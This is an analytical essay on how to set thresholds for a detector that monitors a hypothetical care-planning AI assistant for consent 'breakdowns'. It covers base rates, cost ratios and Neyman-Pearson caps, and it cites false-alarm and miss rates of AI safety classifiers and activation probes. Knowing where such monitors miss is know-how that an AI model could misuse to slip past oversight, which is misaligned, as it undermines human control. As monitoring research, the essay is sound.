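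If a detector caught every intrusion and its false-alarm rate were 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, that share would fall only to 58%. But with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's performance. He argued that people should judge the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to catch, rather than the number of false alarms that could have occurred.

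He then compared his target false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with test results published at the time. Several systems had rates between 10 and 1,000 times too high, which would put their precision between 15% and 0.15%. All the systems that flagged anything unusual had rates at least 10 times too high. A few others came close to the target, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency.

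Even those results may have overstated how well the DARPA systems worked. When the testers introduced attacks that were new to the systems, hit rates fell sharply but false-alarm rates barely changed. Axelsson suspected that the false-alarm rates held steady only because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. A breakdown detector's false-alarm rate could look too low for the same reason if the ordinary decisions in the test came from the same wards and months as its training records.

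### False-alarm rates on language-model traffic

These security systems are 25 years old, but the target is still hard to reach. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter from the AI company Anthropic that checks conversations with its Claude models for attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries, or 1 in 2,000. Some of those flags may have been real attacks, so 0.05% is effectively an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. The figure for the first version of the filter was 0.38%, which Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes as an increase in refusals of harmless queries.

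A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce 500 false flags a year for the care-planning assistant. If its detector also caught 99% of breakdowns, about 1 flag in 50 would be real. That is far better than 1 in 25,000, but the false-alarm rate would still be 50 times too high for half the flags to be real. Achieving both rates would require a d' of about 5.6. With a d' of 3, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would miss 61% of breakdowns.

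The Anthropic figure comes from traffic that is nearly all unrelated to weapons. Detectors wrongly flag harmless requests much more often when they resemble dangerous ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set the threshold of the probe they selected mainly to avoid false alarms on ordinary traffic. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. It also missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a wider range for the first version of Anthropic's filter, which wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26% in a harder one.

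So a false-alarm rate depends on both the detector and the population. Some of the assistant's ordinary decisions concern patients with brain implants who do consent, by any reasonable standard, and these cases look much more like breakdowns than a routine change of medication does. In a brain-stimulation clinic they might make up most of the caseload, which would raise the false-alarm rate and lower precision. But breakdowns would also be more common there, which would raise precision. Suppose the clinic's base rate is 1 in 1,000 and its false-alarm rate is 1.35%, ten times the general one, with half of the breakdowns caught as before. About 1 flag in 28 would then be real, against 1 in 271 for the general assistant. We would need to measure both rates in the clinic to know whether precision would rise or fall.

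### Misreading silence and misreading a flag

At a threshold of 3, about 99.9995% of unflagged decisions are ordinary, but the rest include 5 of the year's 10 breakdowns. The percentage can falsely reassure a hospital manager, because it is high mainly due to the rarity of breakdowns. With the detector off, every decision would go unflagged and 99.999% of them would be ordinary. Axelsson noticed the same effect in intrusion detection and called it the base-rate fallacy in reverse, since the probability that all is well, given no alarm, stays close to 1 whatever the hit rate.

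The detector's contribution is how much the absence of a flag lowers the risk. It multiplies the odds of a breakdown by the miss rate divided by the share of ordinary cases that pass, or (1 − h) / (1 − f). At a threshold of 3, this ratio is about one half, so an unflagged decision has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being a breakdown instead of 1 in 100,000. At a threshold of 0.674, the chance falls to 1 in 7.5 million, but this assumes that every breakdown leaves some trace in the score. If 5% of breakdowns look exactly like ordinary cases, the chance is about 1 in 1.6 million.

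A flag can be informative even when it is probably false. At a threshold of 3, more than 99.6% of flags are false, but a flag still raises the probability of a breakdown about 370-fold. The detector therefore reduces the average number of decisions a reviewer must read to find one breakdown from 100,000 to 271. Whether reading those 271 is worth her time depends on how much worse a miss is than a review, which precision does not measure. At a threshold of −0.09, a flag is close to noise because it less than doubles the probability of a breakdown.

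Precision also averages over flags of very different strength. Under the bell curves, a decision that scores exactly 3 has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being a breakdown, while one that scores 5 has a 27% chance, so a reviewer can learn much more from the score than from the flag alone. But the 27% depends on the bell curve being right in its far tail, where only about 1 ordinary case in 3.5 million should score above 5. A few strange but harmless cases, like the woman with the eye-tracking keyboard, could score that high and make the true chance much lower than 27%.

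### Steps, decisions and conversations

All the figures for the care-planning assistant so far count decisions. Its detector might instead score every step the assistant takes, such as a question to the patient or a look at her records, or it might give one score to a whole conversation. Suppose each decision takes 20 steps and each conversation contains 5 decisions. Suppose too that each breakdown shows up in a single step, that no conversation contains two breakdowns, and that the detector wrongly flags 0.135% of ordinary steps. If false alarms at different steps are independent, the same detector can be described in three ways:

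| Unit | Units a year | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Units wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 20,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 0.135% | 27,000 |
| Decision | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.7% | 26,700 |
| Conversation | 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 12.6% | 25,300 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three false-alarm rates. If a hospital read "0.135%" and assumed it was the rate per decision, it would hire enough reviewers for 1,350 false flags a year but receive nearly 20 times as many.

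But independence is a strong assumption, because an unusual patient could set off the detector at every step, so false alarms would cluster. In the extreme case, all 27,000 flagged steps would fall within 1,350 decisions, or within 270 conversations. The only way to tell where a detector falls between independence and this extreme is to count its flags per decision on real records.

Clustering can distort precision too. In Axelsson's example, a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 records produce 20 real alarms and 10 false ones a day, so two-thirds of the alarms are real. But the 20 real alarms come from two intrusions. If the security officer groups the log into events of 10 records each, and the 10 false alarms fall in different events, he has 12 events to investigate, of which only 2 are intrusions. The same alarms now give a precision of 17%. Axelsson avoided this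 by setting his target per event, and he listed the "unit of analysis problem" among the matters that needed more work.

Long inputs create a similar problem for language-model detectors. Kramár and colleagues tested some probes that score a prompt by the most suspicious tokens (words or pieces of words) anywhere in it. One of these wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. More text gives such a probe more chances to find something that looks bad. The probe they selected averages over short stretches of text before taking the highest value, and its false-alarm rate was 0.7% on short prompts and only 1.2% on long ones. The Anthropic figure of 0.05% is a rate per query, so a conversation of 50 queries would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one flag if the queries were independent.

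The choice of unit also affects the hit rate. A breakdown that shows up in three steps gives the detector three chances to catch it. If it has a 50% chance at each step, and again assuming independence, it would catch 87.5% of such breakdowns per decision. But a larger unit can also count a late flag as a hit. The CoinRun agent asked for help in the right level, but only at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. If the care-planning detector flags the last step of a conversation, the hospital may record a hit even though the assistant acted on the patient's "yes" four decisions earlier.

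## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

To choose a threshold, the hospital has to decide how many unnecessary reviews would be as bad as one missed breakdown. This number is the *miss-to-review cost ratio*. If a review takes ten minutes and a reviewer works 2,000 hours a year, a ratio of 100,000 means that missing one breakdown is as bad as wasting about eight years of a reviewer's work.

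### Deriving the rule

Call the cost of an unnecessary review R, the cost of a miss M, and the probability that a decision is a breakdown, given its score, p. If the detector flags the decision, the hospital wastes a review with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × R. If the detector lets it through, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is cheaper when p × M is the larger of the two, which rearranges to

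p > R / (R + M)

If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag every decision that has more than a 1 in 100,001 chance of being a breakdown, even though nearly all of these flags will be false.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, prove an equivalent result for any *calibrated* model, meaning one whose predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. Calibration is hard to check here because the hospital would need millions of decisions to find out whether breakdowns occur in 1 in 100,000 of the decisions given that probability. It therefore helps to separate the evidence in the score from the rarity of breakdowns.

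The likelihood ratio does this. Multiplying the prior odds of a breakdown by the score's likelihood ratio gives the odds after the score, and flagging is cheaper when those odds exceed R / M. The detector should therefore flag a decision when

likelihood ratio > (ordinary cases per breakdown) × (R / M)

The right-hand side is the critical likelihood ratio, or *beta*. The care-planning assistant has 99,999 ordinary cases per breakdown, so a cost ratio of 100,000 makes beta almost exactly 1. The detector should then flag any score that is more likely in a breakdown than in an ordinary case.

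For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a score x is e raised to the power d'x − d'²/2. Setting this equal to beta and solving for x gives

threshold = d'/2 + ln(beta) / d'

The term d'/2 is the midpoint between the two averages. The other term raises the threshold when beta is above 1 and lowers it when beta is below 1. (If breakdown scores were more spread out than ordinary ones, very low scores would also be evidence of a breakdown, and no single threshold would be the best rule.)

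### What counts as the cost of a miss

M is the harm from a breakdown the detector misses minus the harm from one it catches, so it is smaller than the total harm of a breakdown. Likewise, R is the harm from a false alarm minus the harm from a correct pass.

*Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) illustrates this with a 1991 analysis of lead-poisoning tests. A missed case cost $6,159, and a detected case still cost $4,361 because treatment cost money and much of the harm remained. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63. A miss therefore added $1,798 and a false alarm added $105, which made a miss about 17 times as bad. Dividing $6,159 by $168 would have ignored the costs of correct results and given a ratio of 37. With lead poisoning in 12% of the population, the critical likelihood ratio was 0.43.

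The difference could be small for breakdowns in which people's preferences are still undefined. If the reviewer can't tell what the man with the brain implant consents to any better than the assistant can, catching the breakdown averts less harm. The reviewer might still postpone an irreversible step, so M would not be zero. Kaivanto and Steel make the same point about diseases with no effective treatment, where a correct diagnosis is worth little more than a missed one.

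They also ask whether a threshold should reflect the costs to the patient, the doctor, the hospital, the insurer or the health system. The hospital pays for reviews of the assistant's flags, while the patient bears most of the harm of a miss. A hospital that calculates the ratio from its own budget may therefore get a much lower figure than its patients would choose.

### Three prices for a missed breakdown

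The table applies the rule to the care-planning assistant with d' = 3. The unit of cost is one unnecessary review, and a review is assumed to always correct a flagged breakdown. The last column compares the total cost with that of reviewing all 1,000,000 decisions.

| Cost ratio | Beta | Threshold | Breakdowns missed a year | False flags a year | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
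| 100,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 66,800 | 134,000 | 87% |
| 10 million | 0.01 | −0.035 | 0.012 | 514,000 | 634,000 | 37% |
| 1 billion | 0.0001 | −1.57 | 0.000024 | 942,000 | 966,000 | 3% |

At a cost ratio of 100,000, only about 1 flag in 7,200 marks a real breakdown, but 7,200 reviews cost far less than the miss they prevent. At a ratio of 10 million, the detector flags just over half of all decisions. At 1 billion, reviewers still have to check all but about 58,000 decisions a year, and the hospital might reasonably do without the detector.

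A separation of 3 is generous. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns reproduce a list of d' values for diagnostic tests. Most are between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare. Eyewitness identification of faces has a d' of 0.8, and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer has a d' of 2.0. With a d' of 2, the care-planning detector would save 68% at a cost ratio of 100,000, 5% at 10 million and almost nothing at 1 billion.

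The best threshold also depends on the base rate, which is easy to get wrong by a factor of ten when there are so few breakdowns a year. An error that large moves the threshold by ln(10)/3, or 0.77. If there are really 100 breakdowns a year and a miss is as bad as 100,000 unnecessary reviews, the threshold should be 0.73 instead of 1.5. Leaving it at 1.5 would do as much harm each year as 735,000 unnecessary reviews, compared with 349,000 at 0.73. A tenfold error in the cost ratio moves the threshold by the same amount, because the cost ratio and the odds of a breakdown affect the threshold only through their product.

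Inverting one of the ratios is an easy mistake, and it would do far more damage. Scurich and colleagues consider a rule for giving low-risk airline passengers quicker screening. In one example, wrongly speeding someone through is three times as costly as wrongly holding someone back, and 25% of passengers are low-risk. They give the critical ratio as 1, which is 3 × (25/75), but their formula gives 3 × (75/25), or 9. The same mistake with the care-planning assistant's base rate would move the threshold by 7.7.

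Breakdowns that look exactly like ordinary cases limit how much the rule can help. If 5% of breakdowns are hidden in this way, every score is at least 5% as probable in a breakdown as in an ordinary case, so the likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.05. Once a miss costs more than about 2 million reviews, beta falls below 0.05 and flagging everything has the lowest cost. At a cost ratio of 10 million, a hospital that didn't know about the hidden breakdowns would set the threshold at −0.035 and incur about three times the cost of reviewing every decision. At a cost ratio of 100,000, the same hidden breakdowns would leave the best threshold at 1.5 and reduce the saving only from 87% to 82%.

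### HIV tests and aircraft wings

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the rule in 1954, and commercial weather forecasters adopted it in the 1970s. People in many other fields set thresholds without it. Swets and colleagues examined three HIV blood tests, each giving a continuous reading with a cutoff chosen by the manufacturer. They found no published reason for any of the cutoffs, which corresponded to critical likelihood ratios of 0.40, 1.20 and 1.15. The most lenient test caught 95% of infections and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected samples. Another, about equally accurate, caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%.

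The manufacturers originally chose these cutoffs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and kept them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. The cutoffs also stayed the same across populations, although estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among methadone clinic visitors. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best critical ratio would range from about 3,000 for the donors to about 1 for the methadone clinic visitors. A fixed ratio of 0.40 makes sense for the donors only if a miss is about 8,300 times as bad as a false alarm, and for the methadone clinic visitors only if it is about 3 times as bad.

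Swets and colleagues also describe screening a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom have HIV. Even someone who tests positive on both the screening test and a more conclusive one has only a 13% chance of being infected. That may be enough to justify offering another blood test, which is cheap. But by the rule, telling people that they have HIV would be right only if leaving an infected person uninformed were at least 6.7 times as bad as misinforming a healthy one.

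In aircraft wing inspection, a missed crack can kill everyone on board, while a false alarm takes a plane out of service. This difference favors a low threshold for flagging cracks, but cracks are so rare that a low threshold could ground an unworkable number of sound planes.

In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 used eddy-current displays. Technicians answered only yes or no for each specimen, so each technician's results give a single point on an ROC graph. The points covered almost the whole usable area, with false-alarm rates from 0 to nearly 100%. Some of this spread came from differences in skill, since the average area under the curve ranged from about 0.55 at the worst bases to 0.95 at the best. But Swets and colleagues also saw total inconsistency in the thresholds. They did not estimate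 the costs of misses and false alarms or work out the best threshold, so we can't tell from the study which technicians were too cautious.

### The objection that catastrophe has no price

A hospital might refuse to say how many wasted reviews are as bad as one violation of consent, arguing that the two can't be compared. Similarly, Swets and colleagues note that no court has ever said how many safe people should be kept in hospital to avoid discharging one who turns out to be violent.

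They reply that every threshold implies some view of costs and benefits, even if no one states it. The implied cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm is the number of ordinary cases per breakdown divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold. At a threshold of 3, the likelihood ratio is 90, so the implied cost ratio is 99,999/90, or about 1,100. The table converts these ratios into a reviewer's working time, again at ten minutes a review.

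| Threshold | Miss rate | Implied cost ratio | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1,100 | 23 days |
| 2 | 16% | 22,000 | 2 years |
| 1 | 2.3% | 450,000 | 37 years |
| 0.674 | 1% | 1.2 million | 100 years |
| −0.09 | 0.1% | 12 million | 980 years |

A hospital that sets the threshold at 3 is treating a missed breakdown as no worse than wasting about a month of one reviewer's time, even if it calls the miss a catastrophe.

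Kaivanto and Steel caution that the implied price is the one that would justify the threshold, and it may have nothing to do with why anyone chose it. The hospital may have picked 3 because its staff can handle 1,400 flags a year, so the calculation doesn't prove that the managers care little about consent. But if they find the price indefensible, they have a reason to lower the threshold and hire more reviewers.

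Standard ways of choosing a threshold also imply a cost ratio. Flores and colleagues used a language model to help review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers. In their introductory example, Scurich and colleagues choose the cutoff that maximizes the sum of the hit rate and the share of ordinary cases that pass. For bell curves, this always gives a beta of 1. For the care-planning assistant, maximizing accuracy implies a cost ratio of 1, and maximizing the sum implies a ratio of 99,999. An engineer who switched between these methods could change the relative weight of a missed breakdown by a factor of about 100,000 without realizing it.

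The hospital doesn't need an exact cost ratio. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experts can rarely state one but can often give plausible bounds, and they propose judging a classifier by its average performance between those bounds. Suppose the hospital is sure only that a miss is between 10,000 and 1,000,000 times as bad as a review. The best threshold is then between 2.27 and 0.73. For any ratio in that range, the cost of using a threshold of 1.5 is at most about twice that of using the best one.

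The objection still has some force, because the rule can set a threshold only after someone has decided how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific enquiry inevitably involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable balance of errors "an inherently subjective value judgment". The rule also isn't much help to someone who insists that a miss is infinitely worse, since it then recommends flagging everything.

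### Why the price is not enough

Philosophers study this kind of problem as *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence scientists should require before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Heather Douglas and others later developed the argument. Kaivanto and Steel build on it to ask exactly how much evidence is enough. They argue that nobody can answer this from values alone, because the answer also depends on the base rate, which the philosophical debate had largely neglected.

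Their example is a test for tuberculosis with a d' of 1. They assume throughout that a miss is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, an estimate based on a physician's judgments for the United States in 1971. The best threshold would wrongly flag about 2% of healthy people in the United States, 10% in Romania and 78% in Lusaka province in Zambia. The difference comes entirely from how common the disease is.

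Kaivanto and Steel apply the same reasoning to the 5% false-alarm rate that many sciences accept by convention. Some philosophers have argued that this rate is too strict when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel reply that the argument is incomplete. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the experiment has a d' of 2, the 5% rate is still the best choice when about 36 false hypotheses are tested for every true one. It is too lenient when true hypotheses are rarer than that.

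The care-planning assistant is a more extreme case. Even if a missed breakdown is 1,000 times as bad as a review, the rule gives a threshold of 3.03, at which the detector misses slightly more than half of the breakdowns. Breakdowns are so rare that a factor of 1,000 is too small to justify the extra reviews needed to catch the rest.

A fixed threshold also implies that misses matter less in groups with higher base rates. According to Kaivanto and Steel, tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in US prisons as in the general population. Using the general threshold for prisoners can therefore be interpreted as placing a lower value on their lives. The same would happen if the hospital used a threshold of 3 in a brain-stimulation clinic where 1 decision in 1,000 was a breakdown. If the two score curves stayed the same, the threshold would imply that a miss is as bad as 11 reviews, rather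 than 1,100.

For rare events, a tenfold change in the cost ratio moves the threshold as much as a tenfold change in the base rate, so Kaivanto and Steel overstate the difference when they call the base rate a much more powerful lever than the costs. A high enough cost ratio can offset any rarity, as a ratio of 100,000 does for the care-planning assistant. They are right that a given change in costs has less effect on the share of cases flagged when the threshold is far out in the tail, because few scores lie there.

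Their argument seems to have drawn no direct reply in print, but an older dispute in the philosophy of statistics bears on it. Critics say classical statistical testing commits the base-rate fallacy. Spanos (2010) replies that this charge is itself fallacious, because error probabilities belong to inference procedures and never to events. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reviews a long exchange between Deborah Mayo, Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein. He concludes that Howson's criticisms misunderstand the classical theory, and that Achinstein's more refined version depends on largely undefended assumptions about what we care about when we evaluate hypotheses.

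These replies have less force against a breakdown detector than they might in science. It can be unclear what the base rate of true hypotheses means, but the base rate of breakdowns is just the share of the assistant's million decisions a year that are breakdowns. It is also fairly clear that the hospital cares about the harm from misses and the time spent on reviews. The miss rate and false-alarm rate are properties of the detector, as Spanos would insist, but the hospital can't work out the total harm without knowing how many cases each rate applies to.

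## Capping the miss rate with Neyman-Pearson tests

A hospital that can't agree on a cost ratio, or doesn't know how common breakdowns are, can choose a threshold without either number. It limits one kind of error, such as by missing at most 1% of breakdowns, and looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors of the other kind, in this case false alarms. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson problem, after Neyman and Pearson, who posed and solved it in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933).

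Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. They wanted rules of behaviour that would ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". For the care-planning assistant, the long run spans decades because breakdowns are rare. With 10 breakdowns a year, a 1% miss rate means one missed breakdown a decade on average. That rate gives no assurance about any particular patient.

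### Why the likelihood ratio is best

By the *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, a rule that flags a case when its likelihood ratio is above some constant k catches at least as many breakdowns as any other rule with the same or a lower false-alarm rate.

To see why, compare the ratio rule with a rival that raises no more false alarms. Let S be the set of cases that only the ratio rule flags, and T the set that only the rival flags. Write P_o for the probability that an ordinary case falls in a set, and P_b for the probability that a breakdown does. Every case in S has a likelihood ratio above k, so P_b(S) is at least k × P_o(S). Every case in T has a ratio of k or less, so P_b(T) is at most k × P_o(T). And P_o(T) can't exceed P_o(S), or the rival would raise more false alarms. Therefore

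P_b(S) ≥ k × P_o(S) ≥ k × P_o(T) ≥ P_b(T)

Switching to the rival gives up the breakdowns in S to gain those in T, and there are never more in T.

The proof also works for a limit on misses. If the rival misses no more breakdowns than the ratio rule, P_b(T) is at least P_b(S). Then k × P_o(T) is at least k × P_o(S), so the rival raises at least as many false alarms. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that capping one error and weighing the two errors by cost both lead to a threshold on the likelihood ratio, and only the value of the threshold differs.

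Neyman and Pearson give an example of how a poorer score raises the miss rate. Someone takes five measurements with a known average and tests whether their spread is larger than it should be. The best score measures the spread around the known average. If the true spread is twice the expected one, a test using this score with a 1% false-alarm rate misses the increase 42% of the time. Measuring the spread around the average of the five readings instead wastes some of the information and raises the miss rate to 49%.

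A detector with only a few possible scores may not be able to meet a cap on the miss rate exactly. Suppose it rates cases low, medium or high, and 0.5% of breakdowns are rated low, 2.5% medium and 97% high. Flagging only the high cases misses 3% of breakdowns, and flagging the medium ones too misses 0.5%. The version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma in Rigollet and Tong (2011), *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, handles this by randomizing at the boundary. To miss exactly 1%, the detector would flag 80% of medium cases at random, although two patients with the same score might then be treated differently.

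### Which error to cap

Statisticians usually test the hypothesis that nothing unusual is happening and cap the chance of wrongly rejecting it, which caps false alarms. The mathematics doesn't require this. Neyman and Pearson left the choice to the investigator and compared it to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views.

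When a miss is catastrophic, it makes more sense to reverse the roles, so that the detector treats each decision as a possible breakdown and lets it through only on strong enough evidence that it is ordinary. Rigollet and Tong motivate their method with malignant tumours, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Huang (2026) says in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* that medical screening caps either error, depending on which group the test's designers put first.

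(The names of the errors are a trap here. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, use "type I error" for misclassifying a member of the rare class, which in disease screening is a miss. In ordinary hypothesis testing the same term usually means a false alarm. A vendor's promise to control type I error could refer to either.)

With d' = 3, capping the miss rate at 1% gives a threshold of 0.674 and 250,000 false flags a year. Checking these flags would take about 21 full-time reviewers, at ten minutes per flag.

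If the hospital has only one reviewer, it might instead cap reviews at 10,000 a year. That allows a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the ordinary average. The detector then misses 25% of breakdowns, or two or three a year. To meet both limits, the hospital would need a detector with a d' of about 4.65.

A cap controls one error and leaves the other to the quality of the score:

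| Separation (d') | False flags a year if misses are capped at 1% | Breakdowns missed a year if false flags are capped at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 908,000 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 628,000 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 250,000 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 47,000 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 0.04 |

The main practical drawback of capping misses is that the number of reviewers required depends on how good the detector is. A hospital that promises a 1% miss rate before it knows this may need 52 reviewers or fewer than one.

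A review budget is also much easier to enforce than a cap on misses. The hospital can set the threshold using only scores from ordinary decisions, which are plentiful, and if it sets the threshold too low, the flags will overwhelm reviewers within days. A cap on misses requires scores from real breakdowns, and the hospital may not notice when the miss rate exceeds the cap. Suppose the hospital believes that d' is 3 and sets the threshold at 0.674, but d' is really 2. The detector will still raise 250,000 false flags a year, as the hospital expects, but it will miss 9% of breakdowns instead of 1%.

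### The price hidden in a cap

Feng and colleagues fault cost-based methods because assigning a cost to each error can be "difficult or immoral". Huang similarly notes that harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to cost precisely. A cap lets the hospital avoid setting a cost, but like any threshold it implies one. Neyman and Pearson's original derivation combined the two errors into one quantity, with a constant that weighs one against the other, and used the cap to fix that constant. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021), as its title indicates, uses the same link to solve problems with caps by treating them as problems with costs.

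The 1% cap leads to a threshold of 0.674. On average, the detector raises about 25,000 false flags for each breakdown caught at this threshold, but lowering it slightly further would add about 1.2 million for each additional breakdown caught. The cap therefore treats a miss as about 1.2 million times as bad as an unnecessary review, while the budget of 10,000 reviews treats it as about 8,400 times as bad. Two managers who disagree about whether to cap misses at 1% or reviews at 10,000 implicitly disagree by a factor of about 140 about how bad a miss is.

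A fixed cap on the miss rate, like a fixed threshold, implies that a miss is less bad relative to a false alarm where breakdowns are more common. In the brain-stimulation clinic, where 1 decision in 1,000 involves a breakdown, the 1% cap implies that a miss is only about 12,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

The hospital can apply the cap without knowing the base rate, which helps when breakdowns are too rare to count reliably. But it does need the base rate to estimate how many breakdowns it will miss. At a 1% miss rate, it would miss one breakdown a decade if there are 10 a year, and one a year if there are 100. A cap is a reasonable way to express a commitment to patients, but the hospital should still work out how many extra false alarms it is accepting to prevent one more miss, and change the cap if it can't justify that number.

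### A cap of zero

Lowering the cap on the miss rate toward zero, as one might when a single miss is unacceptable, raises the false-alarm rate. The table shows by how much when d' = 3.

| Highest miss rate allowed | Threshold | False flags a year | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.72 | 43,000 | 52,000 |
| 1% | 0.674 | 250,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.01% | −0.72 | 764,000 | 78 million |
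| 1 in a million | −1.75 | 960,000 | 1.7 billion |
| 0 | none | 999,990 | infinite |

A miss rate of exactly zero requires flagging every score that a breakdown could produce, which under bell curves means every score.

A zero cap can be useful when the overlap is only partial. In the glaucoma example, no diseased eye gives a reading below 10, so a doctor can safely clear anyone with a lower reading. To do the same for consent, the hospital would need some fact about a decision that makes a breakdown impossible. A low score isn't enough, because it only makes a breakdown unlikely.

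### Breakdowns of more than one kind

Rigollet and Tong point out that computing the best test requires knowing both distributions. For the care-planning assistant, the distribution of breakdowns is the hard one to know, partly because breakdowns can take very different forms.

Besides the man with the brain implant, imagine a patient with dementia who agrees to whatever anyone proposes. Suppose the detector computes a reversal score, which measures how far today's answer departs from earlier wishes, and an acquiescence score, which measures how readily the patient agrees to incompatible plans. Among ordinary patients, the two scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Implant breakdowns raise only the mean reversal score, to 3, and dementia breakdowns raise only the mean acquiescence score, also to 3.

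The best test for implant breakdowns flags reversal scores above 0.674, regardless of acquiescence. It misses 1% of implant breakdowns and 75% of dementia breakdowns, because it flags dementia breakdowns only as often as it flags ordinary patients. Neyman and Pearson recognized this problem in 1933. They drew a cloud of points for the hypothesis under test and two more for alternatives, and showed that the best region for detecting one alternative was not the best for detecting the other.

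Statisticians call a test *uniformly most powerful* if it is best against every alternative. Such a test exists when a single score follows a bell curve and breakdowns raise its average by an unknown amount. Whatever the amount, a higher score is stronger evidence of a breakdown, so the best test with a 1% false-alarm rate flags every score above the 99th percentile of ordinary scores. Neyman and Pearson add that knowing the probability of each alternative would not improve such a test. But if some breakdowns raise the score and others lower it, no uniformly most powerful test exists.

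Such a test is also less helpful when the hospital caps misses. It determines which cases to flag first, but the hospital still has to decide where to stop, which depends on the breakdowns that are hardest to detect. If d' could be anything from 2 to 4, keeping misses below 1% means setting the threshold for a d' of 2, which produces 628,000 false flags a year.

When no test is best against every kind of breakdown, the hospital can use a *minimax*, or worst-case, test, chosen by comparing rules on the kind of breakdown each handles worst. In the example with two scores, flagging any patient with either score above 0.77 keeps misses at 1% for both kinds, but raises 393,000 false flags a year instead of 250,000. (The exact minimax rule also flags some patients who are just below the threshold on both scores, but it does only very slightly better.) With ten kinds of breakdown, each with its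 own independent score, a rule of this form would need a threshold of about 1.16 and raise 732,000 false flags.

A worst-case guarantee covers only the kinds of breakdown that someone has thought to include. Adding every conceivable kind doesn't solve this, because some might look exactly like ordinary cases. A test could catch 99% of those breakdowns only by also flagging 99% of ordinary cases.

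Wassily Hoeffding's well-known test, described in *Universal Neyman-Pearson Classification with a Known Hypothesis* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2022), needs no list. It applies to repeated observations from a source whose ordinary distribution is known, and it raises an alarm when the observed frequencies differ too much from the ordinary ones. As observations accumulate, its errors shrink at the same exponential rate as those of the best test for the true alternative. But when each observation can take more than two values, its false-alarm rate is higher by a factor that also grows with the number of observations. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas remove this extra factor by using some examples from the alternative.

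That is impressive for something like a faulty sensor, which produces thousands of readings from the same fault. It is much less useful for consent, because each patient's decision may provide only one observation, and the next breakdown may be of a different kind.

### What a distance score assumes

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a score that measures distance from the training data can be the best score only if it ranks cases in the same order as the likelihood ratio. Whether it does depends on where breakdowns lie, so treating it as the best score requires an assumption about breakdowns, even though it may seem not to.

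In the example with two scores, a distance detector would add the squares of the reversal and acquiescence scores. This is the minimax test if a breakdown can shift the pair of scores by 3 in any direction. But to keep misses at 1%, it must flag 62% of ordinary cases, compared with 39% for the rule that checks each score for high values. Some of the extra flags go to patients whose wishes are unusually steady, which is little reason to doubt their consent. If the detector combined 100 independent scores this way, and a breakdown still shifted them by a total distance of 3, it would have to flag about 96% of ordinary cases.

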